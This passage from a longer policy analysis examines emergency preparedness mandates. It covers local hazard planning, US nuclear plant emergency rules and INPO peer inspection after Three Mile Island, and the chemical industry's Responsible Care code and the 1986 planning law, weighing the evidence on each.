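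### Pressure on the local governments themselves

The state chose to put only light pressure on the cities. Researchers who study planning for floods, storms and earthquakes distinguish two kinds of mandate that a higher government can impose on local councils. A coercive mandate prescribes what a local plan must contain and threatens sanctions against councils that miss deadlines or submit poor plans. A cooperative mandate requires councils to go through a planning process, offers them money and technical help, and lets them choose the measures.

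*Coercive versus cooperative policies* (May and Burby, 1996) compared Florida's coercive approach with the cooperative approach of New South Wales, Australia. Where local governments were not committed to the policy, coercion produced more compliance with the required procedures and more effort towards the policy's aims. Where they were committed, cooperation worked at least as well, and May and Burby thought it might sustain that commitment better over time. California's masonry law fits this pattern. Its flexibility did no harm in Los Angeles, which had already acted, but it allowed reluctant councils to do no more than send owners a letter.

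The plans also differed in quality. In *Coercive and Cooperative Intergovernmental Mandates*, Berke, Dixon and Ericksen (1997) examined regional plans from Florida and from New Zealand, which had a cooperative mandate. Florida's plans had a stronger factual basis and regulatory policies, while New Zealand's had stronger goals. Berke, Dixon and Ericksen recommend combining Florida's funding, technical support and selective coercion with New Zealand's efforts to build political commitment. Florida is the coercive example in both studies, so some of the effect may come from its other characteristics, such as its exposure to hurricanes. *Coercive versus cooperative pollution control*, which compares state programmes against soil erosion from building sites, gives the finding broader support. The more successful states used coercion against both builders and local governments, and had enough staff.

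Local governments often lack commitment for the same reasons that households neglect rare disasters. In *Governing Land Use in Hazardous Areas with a Patchwork System*, May and Deyle (1998) review research showing that local governments discount risks they have not experienced and put other problems first. Dangerous land, such as a plot with an ocean view, is also often valuable. A council's willingness to act depends more on its resources and on local political demands than on the level of risk. May and Deyle find that mandates do lead councils to write more and better plans, but the changes are marginal rather than widespread. More local governments adopted earthquake measures in California than in Washington State, which has similar seismic danger but fewer mandates, though California has also had more earthquakes. Even in California, many councils did not fully carry out the policies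 they adopted.

Councils that plan only because they have to may do no more than the rules require. *Study shows little improvement in mandated disaster plans despite required updates* (University of Kansas, 2023) reports that local plans written under a federal mandate tend to be just above the minimum quality needed to stay eligible for federal money.

Simple comparisons between states can also overstate how much such plans reduce losses. The planning scholar Raymond Burby compared insured damage to homes from 226 American disasters between 1994 and 2000, leaving out earthquakes. Insurance Journal (2002) reported his finding that losses averaged $64 a head in states that required local plans for natural hazards, 30 per cent less than the $92 in states that did not. Burby later allowed for other differences between places and estimated that total insured losses to homes would have been only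 about 1 per cent lower if every state had required local plans that covered hazards. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them suggests that most of the original difference had other causes. The estimated saving was still $213m, give or take $98m, so the plans probably did some good. The effect may be small partly because a land-use plan mainly influences where people build next, while most of the homes that a disaster hits were built before the plan was adopted.

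## Nuclear plants before and after Three Mile Island

Before 1980, the federal government only advised states and towns near American nuclear plants to prepare for an accident. From 1980, a plant's operating licence depended on the states' and towns' emergency plans. The companies that ran the plants also created their own inspection body, which became perhaps the most admired example of self-regulation in a dangerous industry.

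### Advice without a duty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. In the 1970s it required a company to have an acceptable emergency plan for the site before its plant could start operating, and to hold a drill at least once a year. Beyond the site, state and local governments were responsible for warning, sheltering and evacuating people, but no federal law required them to plan for a nuclear accident. The NRC offered them guidance and training, and it reviewed state plans. It sent a letter of concurrence if a plan was good enough, but it licensed reactors even in states that had not received one.

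*Areas Around Nuclear Facilities Should Be Better Prepared For Radiological Emergencies* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how well this had worked. GAO visited 11 nuclear sites and surveyed the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, all of which replied. Forty-one of these had some kind of plan for a peacetime nuclear emergency, but the NRC had found every essential element in only 10 plans. Nine states had tested their plan in a full-scale drill, 16 had held drills with some of the people who would have to respond, and 16 had never tested their plan.

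Even the figure of 10 was partly the result of an easier test. The NRC's first checklist had 154 elements, and no state passed it in 1975 or 1976. In March 1977 the NRC cut the list to 70, and half of the 20 plans under review then passed. Eighteen states with working reactors had no letter of concurrence, and 40 per cent of the country's licensed reactors were in states whose plans the NRC had not reviewed.

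None of the 26 states with commercial reactors rated itself unprepared, though about a quarter called their preparedness borderline. GAO had reason to doubt these ratings. Near one plant, neither the state nor the local plan addressed evacuation, although the plant's operators regarded it as the main way to protect the public. A community within six miles of another plant had no plan, and its officials said nobody had told them they needed one. During an incident at a Colorado reactor in 1978, the operators evacuated part of the plant before they told any state or local official. They then supplied the wrong weather data, and some responders positioned themselves in a potentially hazardous area.

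The auditors' findings allow a comparison of preparedness under different degrees of pressure.

| Who had to respond | Pressure in 1979 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of commercial plants, on their own sites | Plan required for a licence, yearly drills, inspection | Plans, equipment and training well developed |
| States and towns near commercial plants | Guidance, training and voluntary review | Some generally prepared, others not |
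| Towns near military and federal research sites | Little or no information about the danger | Detailed nuclear plans in 3 of 10 towns, and no drills with the site |

Two of those three towns had written their plans for commercial reactors under construction nearby. Preparedness therefore rose with pressure, but the groups also differed in other ways. A company that owns a reactor employs radiation specialists and loses a valuable asset if an accident gets out of control, while a county sheriff has no such staff or asset. Some officials in towns near research sites also worked at those sites and saw little danger. The comparison suggests that a legal duty increases preparedness, but it cannot separate the effect of that duty from the effects of ability and motive.

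### The regulator's objection and the accident

GAO recommended that the NRC let new plants operate only where state and local emergency plans contained all the essential elements, and that plants arrange for local agencies to join annual drills. The NRC objected in December 1978. It thought a plant's location and design already made it safe enough, and that state and local plans added protection but were not essential for a licence. It also believed that local officials had coped with many other kinds of disaster. The General Services Administration warned that making licences depend on the plans could become a major obstacle to licensing.

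The NRC's argument depended on serious accidents being very unlikely. A 1975 study for the NRC had estimated that lightning, hurricanes and tornadoes together were about 2,000 times more likely to kill a person than a nuclear plant was. The NRC later appointed a review group, which found that the accident probabilities were based on too little data and advised against accepting the estimates uncritically. If the probability was that uncertain, it was a weak reason to leave the plans untested.

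The accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, two days before the date on GAO's report. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, the operators misread what was happening, and much of the reactor core melted. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Well over 100,000 people left the wider area. Local evacuation plans covered only about five miles around the plant, so officials had to draft plans for ten and twenty miles during the crisis. Little radiation escaped, and the poor planning probably caused more fear than physical harm. The auditors had done their work before the accident, so their criticism did not rely on hindsight.

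The NRC soon changed its position. In June its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told GAO that the NRC would write new rules, and that two commissioners wanted to let plants start operating only if satisfactory plans were in place and would be exercised periodically. In a later study of Rancho Seco, a plant in California, GAO said the accident had prompted this review. GAO had made much the same case before the accident but had not persuaded the NRC.

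### What the 1980 rule required

The NRC published its rule on 19 August 1980. Cutchin, a lawyer for the NRC's staff, told the judges in a Pennsylvania licensing case that it took effect on 3 November. To get or keep an operating licence, a company had to submit state and local emergency plans as well as its own. The NRC would then decide whether preparedness on and off the site gave reasonable assurance that people would be adequately protected. It relied on the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the state and local plans.

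The two agencies issued 16 planning standards. A plan had to state who was in charge, how officials would classify an emergency and warn the public, what equipment they had, how they would measure radiation, and how they would treat casualties. It also had to provide for training and periodic exercises. Plant staff had to notify outside authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, even a minor one, so that the response could start before any radiation escaped.

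The standards set two zones around each plant. Within about ten miles, where the main danger was direct exposure to a radioactive cloud, authorities had to be ready to evacuate or shelter people. Within about 50 miles, they had to be ready to control contaminated food, milk and water. Emergency planning had previously covered five miles or less. An expert group had recommended the ten-mile zone in 1978 as the area most likely to need immediate action in a large release. The group accepted that planning could not be based on the most severe accident imaginable, so the rule did not guarantee protection from the very worst accidents.

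To get FEMA's formal approval, a site needed a written plan that met the standards, at least one exercise that federal officials had watched, and a public meeting. If the NRC found serious weaknesses at a working plant, the company had 120 days to have them corrected. The NRC then had to decide whether to shut the plant down, take some other action or do nothing.

### Slow compliance and easy exercises

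The NRC's draft rule gave operating plants until 1 April 1981 to put the plans into effect. More than two years after that date, FEMA had formally approved only 18 of 53 operating sites, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1983). GAO's *Further Actions Needed To Improve Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* (1984) reported that FEMA had approved 24 of 54 by March 1984 and did not expect to approve the rest before September 1985.

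These figures understate the mandate's effectiveness. In 1979 only nine states had held a full-scale drill, but by 1984 all 54 sites had state and local plans and had tested them in an exercise. The NRC and FEMA also argued that a site without formal approval could still be prepared. But much of the improvement may have come from fear after Three Mile Island. The accident and the rule affected the whole country at almost the same time, so no group of plants experienced one without the other.

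The exercises were a weaker test than their number suggests. GAO examined reports on 31 of them, from 17 sites. In 11, FEMA had judged the scenario unsatisfactory, but it still concluded in all but one case that the area was adequately prepared. In another 12, the simulated release of radiation was too small to test whether officials could protect the public, and FEMA did not require any of these to be repeated. About three-quarters of these 31 exercises were therefore too easy in some important respect. The states and power companies wrote the scenarios, FEMA had set no minimum requirements for them, and all the exercises were announced in advance.

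Even easy exercises could expose serious faults that nobody would find by reading a plan. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, 12 of 13 sirens in one county failed to sound in a July 1982 test. After an exercise at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, about half the people surveyed in one county had heard the sirens but did not know what to do. But the information did not always reach the agency that could act on it. More than two years after the Oyster Creek exercise, FEMA had still not sent the NRC its results, and the NRC had no system for detecting missing reports.

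The standards also varied from place to place. Preparedness near the Indian Point plant in New York was found inadequate partly because there were no written agreements with the bus companies that would help in an evacuation. Eleven other sites lacked similar agreements with supporting organisations, but FEMA had found all of them adequate. Organisations have less reason to spend money on complying with a mandate when its inspectors disagree about what counts as compliance.

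At Indian Point, the NRC also had to decide whether to use its strongest penalty, closing the plant. After two findings of inadequate preparedness and two 120-day periods for corrections, one county still refused to take part. In June 1983 the NRC let the plant keep operating, because it did not want to punish the owners for something outside their control and because New York State had drawn up a plan to take over the county's duties. FEMA declared preparedness adequate three months later. The threat of closure seems to have moved the state to act, but other companies also learned from the decision that the NRC would try hard to avoid closing a plant.

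### Who had the duty and who had to pay

The rule penalised power companies for failures by governments they did not control. Neither the NRC nor FEMA could order a county to write a plan, so the company had to persuade it. Counties and towns soon realised how much bargaining power this gave them. Zion, Illinois, refused to join further exercises until the local power company had paid for an earlier one, and after two years of negotiation the company agreed. St Lucie County, Florida, asked for about $40m in items, including a bridge and a fire station, but did not get them.

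Some of these demands were reasonable, since emergency equipment costs money and the company and its customers benefit from the reactor. By 1984 at least 17 states had passed laws requiring power companies to help pay for local preparations. New York's fees raised $575,000, and the public authority that owned part of Indian Point had spent another $8m on training, services and equipment. Most officials GAO asked thought the companies should pay, but they often disagreed about which items were nuclear costs and which the county needed anyway for floods and fires.

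The amounts were usually small compared with the value of a reactor. GAO (1983) told Congress in August 1983 that plans had improved substantially, but it still doubted whether there were enough resources and public awareness to carry them out.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company built the Shoreham plant in Suffolk County, New York, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. In 1983 the county legislature decided that no plan could protect residents, because an evacuation would have to move many people along a narrow island with few roads. It refused to take part in planning, and the state's governor supported it. By then the plant had cost more than $3.2bn.

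The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do the work of the missing officials. When FEMA reviewed the plan in March 1984, it found more than 30 deficiencies. It also asked whether the company had the legal authority to carry it out. To protect the public, a company would need the powers to close schools, direct traffic and order an evacuation, which normally belong to governments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a public interest group, also pointed out a conflict of interest, because managers might delay an evacuation in the hope of bringing the reactor under control.

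Supporters of the plant made an equally serious objection, that the rule let local politicians veto a federal licensing decision. Congress had anticipated this problem and allowed the NRC to accept a company's plan if the plan gave enough protection. In 1987 the NRC's *Evaluation of the Adequacy of Off-Site Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* set out how the agency would judge such plans. It would assume that officials who had refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency and would probably follow the company's plan. It is plausible that they would try, but officials who have never practised with a plan may not carry it out well.

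The change came too late for Shoreham. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for $1, and the NRC granted a full-power licence, but the plant never operated commercially. It ultimately cost more than $5bn, and Long Island's electricity customers paid much of that through their bills. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire opened in 1990, with a company plan covering the nearby part of Massachusetts, whose government had refused to participate. But the long delay had helped bankrupt Seabrook's main owner.

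Only part of Shoreham's cost should be counted as a cost of requiring preparedness. The plant was years late and far over budget before the dispute, and many residents opposed nuclear power for other reasons. The closure may also have had some safety benefit. NRC officials told GAO that probably nobody would build a plant at Shoreham or Indian Point today, because so many people live nearby.

Much of the waste came from the timing. In 1979 GAO had proposed eliminating a site during licensing if local authorities could not assure the public's safety, but at Shoreham the decisive test came when the plant was nearly complete. If the company had needed the county's agreement before it started building, a refusal would have meant losing only a site, not a nearly finished plant. In 1989 the NRC introduced licences that let a company settle emergency planning before construction.

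The NRC is now revising its requirements again. In March 2026 it affirmed an optional set of rules for new reactors that base emergency planning much more on calculations of each design's risks (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). It has also proposed a larger overhaul, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A small reactor with less radioactive material may well need a smaller planning zone than an old one. But planning would then rely more on estimates of the risk of rare accidents, and such estimates have misled the industry before.

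### The industry's own inspectors

A presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that operated an American nuclear plant joined. Several of its early leaders came from the navy's nuclear submarine programme, which had a reputation for strict training and for reporting mistakes to senior officers.

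INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team spends a week or more watching operators and maintenance crews at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its leaders discuss the findings with the company's chief executive, and for many years they also showed every plant's grade to the chief executives at an annual meeting. A chief executive with a poor grade had to face peers who knew how difficult the work was and were unlikely to accept excuses.

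The grades also affect insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies jointly own, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity during long closures. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. A company that ignored INPO's criticism therefore risked paying more for insurance or, in an extreme case, losing cover. The chemical industry's code of the same era had no comparable inspections in its early years.

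The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He argued that Three Mile Island had convinced the companies that they shared one fate, because a serious accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them, however well the others ran theirs. The NRC showed this in 1979 when it had other reactors by the same manufacturer shut down for changes. Executives therefore had a selfish reason to care how other companies ran their plants, and over time they came to regard following INPO's standards as part of professional conduct.

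Shared danger alone would probably not have been enough because, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model, careless neighbours can also discourage a firm from taking precautions. INPO let companies identify and embarrass the careless ones. Rees also stressed the importance of the NRC, the government agency with the power to close plants. A company that defied INPO knew that the NRC was watching too. INPO's members could accept its demands partly because the likely alternative was more detailed regulation.

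Plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the mid-1990s. We cannot attribute the change to INPO alone, because in the same period the NRC tightened its own rules and companies gained experience, and a reactor that runs without interruption earns more money. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, which avoids the problem of self-selection but leaves no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

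INPO benefited from some unusual conditions. The industry had only a few dozen companies, so executives could know one another. Most of the companies were regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping a distant company run its reactor better. Executives had also just watched an accident destroy a nearly new reactor, which made the danger hard to dismiss.

### Two failures

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management in the preceding years. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, therefore had good evidence that its peers thought badly of the plant, but the company changed little.

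After the shutdown, INPO had far more influence. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company's leaders a scathing letter saying the plant was not ready to restart. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the first reactor restarted only in 1989. The case supports Rees on the value of the regulator but weakens the claim that shame before one's peers is enough. INPO had diagnosed the problem early, and the NRC's order made the company act on it. The NRC's own monitoring also fell short, since it had inspectors based at the plant but learned of the sleeping operators from an informant.

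INPO and the NRC both failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

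Staff had seen warning signs, including rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid during a refuelling stop in 2000 and filters in the building that had been clogging with rust for years. In 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next scheduled stop. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then allowed it to run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

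FirstEnergy spent roughly $600m on repairs and replacement electricity, and the plant stayed closed for two years. In 2006 the company accepted $28m in penalties to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC. The risk to strangers cannot fully explain the company's neglect, because the company itself lost so much. Its managers saved the certain cost of an early inspection and discounted a danger they had no recent experience of. The Davis-Besse reactor came from the same manufacturer as the one damaged at Three Mile Island, so the managers had more reason than most to remember that accident, but by 2002 it was 23 years in the past.

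These two cases show that peer inspectors can miss a serious fault, and that a company can ignore them when they find one. They do not show that INPO was useless, since nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often either failure happens, because INPO keeps its evaluations and grades confidential. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the NRC's refusal to release safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because disclosure might discourage INPO from sharing more. The public therefore has to take INPO's account of its own effectiveness on trust more than it does the NRC's.

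### Whether a regulator can require a safety culture

Sleeping operators and ignored rust are symptoms of a weak safety culture. Both plants had written procedures, trained staff and licences, but they lacked managers who would reliably put safety ahead of convenience or output, and employees who would report problems and expect somebody to listen.

In June 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement listing nine traits of a good safety culture, such as leaders who show their commitment to safety in their decisions and a workplace where people can raise concerns without fear. The NRC expects the companies it regulates to develop these traits, but the statement is not a rule, so the NRC cannot fine a company merely for having a poor safety culture.

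There are good reasons for this restraint. A rule needs a standard that inspectors can apply consistently, and FEMA had struggled to be consistent even about bus agreements and radiation meters. If a company could be fined for bad answers to a staff survey, its managers would have an incentive to coach staff or make them afraid to answer honestly, which might damage the openness the rule was meant to create.

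Surveys are still informative when less depends on their results. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed an INPO survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites and found that sites with better safety-culture scores tended to perform better on several safety measures. The relationship may run in both directions, since a strong culture can prevent faults and people at a plant with few faults may think better of its management.

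Regulators can, however, require some of the conduct that a good culture produces. Federal rules forbid nuclear companies to punish workers who report safety concerns, and they require plants to identify and correct faults. NRC inspectors look for patterns behind individual faults, such as repeated failures to follow up on known problems. The NRC can also ask a plant with a poor record to have outsiders assess its culture. When the NRC let Davis-Besse restart in 2004, it ordered independent assessments of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. That order was enforceable, but it applied to only one company and came after the damage.

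## Chemical plants: an industry code and an unfunded planning law

In December 1984, a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,000 to 20,000. In the United States, the largest chemical companies responded with a voluntary code called Responsible Care, and Congress passed a law in 1986 that required local committees to plan for chemical emergencies. The code and the law were both weaker than the arrangements at nuclear plants, and the law gave the committees no regular funding.

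### What the companies promised

The companies that wrote the code belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) attributes their motive to the industry's worsening reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

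The association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, the safe use of products, and emergency response. The emergency response code dealt most directly with preparedness and grew out of a programme the association had started in 1985. Under this code, the association asked managers to work with local officials and tell the plants' neighbours about the risks.

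The codes specified activities but not results. Members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but each company decided how much to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Chief executives of leading companies also pressed companies that were behind at regional meetings. But nobody from outside had to check the reports, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limited the penalties the association could impose.

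*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two tests of members' promise to share their safety and environmental policies with the public. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by other member companies, a repeat of the test found that a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information. The reviewers had looked at how companies managed the code but had not audited the companies.

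### What the code did for the industry's reputation

The code does seem to have protected companies' share prices from one another's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 92 accidents, excluding Bhopal, that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the adoption of the code, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and after the code was adopted the loss was negligible.

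Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not explain the fall, which suggests that investors had not simply forgotten the disaster. The figure for the years before Bhopal is less certain, because only about 4 per cent of their observations come from that period.

After 1989, an accident hurt other companies' share prices less if the company responsible was a member. But members' shares held up no better than non-members' when another company had an accident, so investors do not seem to have treated membership as proof that a company was safe. Barnett and King think openness is the more likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours and briefed local officials, so an accident came as less of a shock.

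This kind of reassurance benefits the industry whether or not its plants become safer, and it may weaken the incentive to make them safer. Nuclear executives accepted peer inspection because they feared for their shared reputation. If a code removes that fear by improving public relations, the better companies have less reason to press the careless ones.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit.

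Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

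They also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members started to cut their emissions faster from 1990, whereas members continued at about their old pace. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. A member could therefore have presented its falling emissions as a success for the code even if its competitors were cutting theirs faster. However, members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

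Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their method relied on conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining the code becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but that pressure should not by itself make Dow's Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant also improves, the code is a more likely cause.

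A working paper for the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covers 2,735 plants and finds no reduction in members' pollution per employee compared with that of similar non-members. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction of 6 per cent.

### Members' accidents

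The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, which is the strongest evidence for voluntary codes. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. The code prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants under the main method, a cut of 69 per cent, and 0.66 under a second method.

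Neither figure appears in the raw data, where members had more accidents than non-members. The economists' slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the recorded rates and the main method's estimates, shown here per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members if they had not joined, estimated | Members having joined, estimated |
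|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents and breaches related to the code | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The case for the code depends on the fourth column, which nobody could observe. The two methods fill it in differently.

The second method, propensity score matching, compares members with non-members that were similarly likely to join, based on recorded characteristics such as size. It assumes that no unrecorded difference between the two groups affects accidents. If the estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants is correct, members would have had about 2.25 per 100 without the code, so the code cut accidents by around 29 per cent.

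That assumption may well be wrong. Suppose two plants each have 500 workers and the same inspection record, but one runs a more explosive process that no database records. If its owner joins the code because it has more to fear from an accident, matching will compare a dangerous plant with a safer one and underestimate the benefit of joining. Results from the main method showed signs of this pattern, since unrecorded traits that made companies more likely to join were also associated with more accidents.

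Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's main method is to try to get around the problem with an instrument, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on its accidents. A lottery for membership would be ideal. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them could keep the code's promise on pollution at little extra cost and get publicity for joining.

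The larger estimate is therefore correct only if the share of hazardous air pollutants has no separate connection with accidents. The economists argue that it has none. Companies meet the pollution rules by burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, but prevent accidents by controlling pressure, heat and sources of ignition. Different agencies enforce the two sets of rules. Even so, plants that emit these pollutants may use different processes from other plants, and engineers who install new pollution controls may notice other faults. In either case the method would attribute to the code some of the effect of those processes or of the pollution rules.

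Later research gives another reason for doubt. In the accident study, companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. An appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), which also studies the code, reports that such companies were less likely to be members. The 2014 draft had predicted this, because companies already paying for pollution controls would not want further costs. The two studies cover different years, so the relationship may have changed. But an instrument is less convincing when researchers can explain its effect equally well in either direction.

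The large estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant. The table also gives a higher estimated rate without the code for process accidents and breaches related to the code (6.70) than for all accidents (4.31), which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. The two figures come from separate calculations, and errors of this size are possible with only 304 accidents in 23,780 yearly observations of plants.

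Even the smaller estimate would be a considerable achievement for a voluntary programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value it at $180m a year in avoided losses, and the larger estimate at about $800m. They multiplied the number of accidents prevented at 1,037 member plants by $26m of property damage per accident. But their data contain only 7,929 yearly observations of member plants, which suggests that fewer than 700 plants were members in a typical year. The savings were therefore probably at least a third lower than they calculated.

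None of the accidents behind these estimates was on the scale of Bhopal, and everyday safety is a weak predictor of a plant's risk of a rare disaster. The study also measured prevention rather than preparedness, since a good emergency plan would reduce the casualties per accident, not the number of accidents. None of the research on members' accidents or pollution isolates the effect of the emergency response code.

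### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

A company bears much of the cost of its own accidents. An explosion destroys its equipment, injures its staff, stops production and raises its insurance premiums. In Barnett and King's study, the shares of companies responsible for accidents fell by about 1.4 per cent on average, and by a further 2.6 points if an employee died. Most of the harm from legal pollution, by contrast, falls on other people.

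The remedies for accidents and pollution also differ in cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that accidents fall when senior managers pay more attention to safety, which the code encouraged by requiring self-audits and a signed report. Workers then follow the managers' instructions willingly because their own lives are at risk. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, which takes money as well as management attention.

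On this view, a voluntary code works best when it reminds companies of something already in their interest. This explanation fits the earlier drill example, where knowing the true risk did not make the drills worth their cost to the company. It would be more persuasive if someone had predicted the difference before seeing the results.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also had fewer planned government safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A company might have joined for that reason alone. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran regard self-regulation as an addition to government regulation, since every plant in their study, member or not, was subject to the same safety laws.

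### When outside checks became compulsory

The association eventually added the checks its critics had asked for. From 2005, it required members to have an independent auditor certify how they managed the code. The first certifications were due by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew them every three years.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification made plants safer, using 10,315 observations of 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members, so that a general improvement in the industry would not be mistaken for an effect of certification. They found no statistically significant effect, with or without allowing for self-selection.

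Even the 2014 draft, which used a larger sample, could have missed a large effect. It counted 55 accidents at members' plants in 16 years. Members averaged 3.2 accidents a year before certification and 3.8 afterwards, while non-members averaged about six in both periods. The draft's main estimate is that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 fewer to 0.6 more. Members had only about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year, so certification could have halved them without the study detecting it.

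In the draft, Li and colleagues also applied a method similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. The code may have helped mainly in its early years, while the memory of Bhopal was fresh, or non-members may have caught up. The earlier study may also have overestimated the effect.

Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' once certification began. If so, outside checks helped enforce the promise to cut pollution, which members had the least reason of their own to keep.

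### A duty to plan with no regular budget

In August 1985, eight months after Bhopal, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which made planning for such leaks a legal duty nationwide.

Each state had to divide itself into districts and appoint a local emergency planning committee for each. The committee had to include firefighters, police, health officials, journalists, community groups and plant representatives. It had to complete a plan by October 1988 and review it every year. The plan had to identify the dangerous sites, describe how officials would warn and evacuate people, and set a schedule for training and exercises. Plants that held listed chemicals above certain quantities had to notify the authorities, name an emergency coordinator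 and report any serious release immediately.

A plant could be fined for withholding information, but a committee that wrote no plan faced no federal fine, and it received no regular federal budget for writing one. Some states charged plants a fee to support the committees, and from the 1990s the federal government offered grants funded by fees on companies that shipped hazardous materials. Even so, many committees depended on volunteers and on the time local officials could spare from other work.

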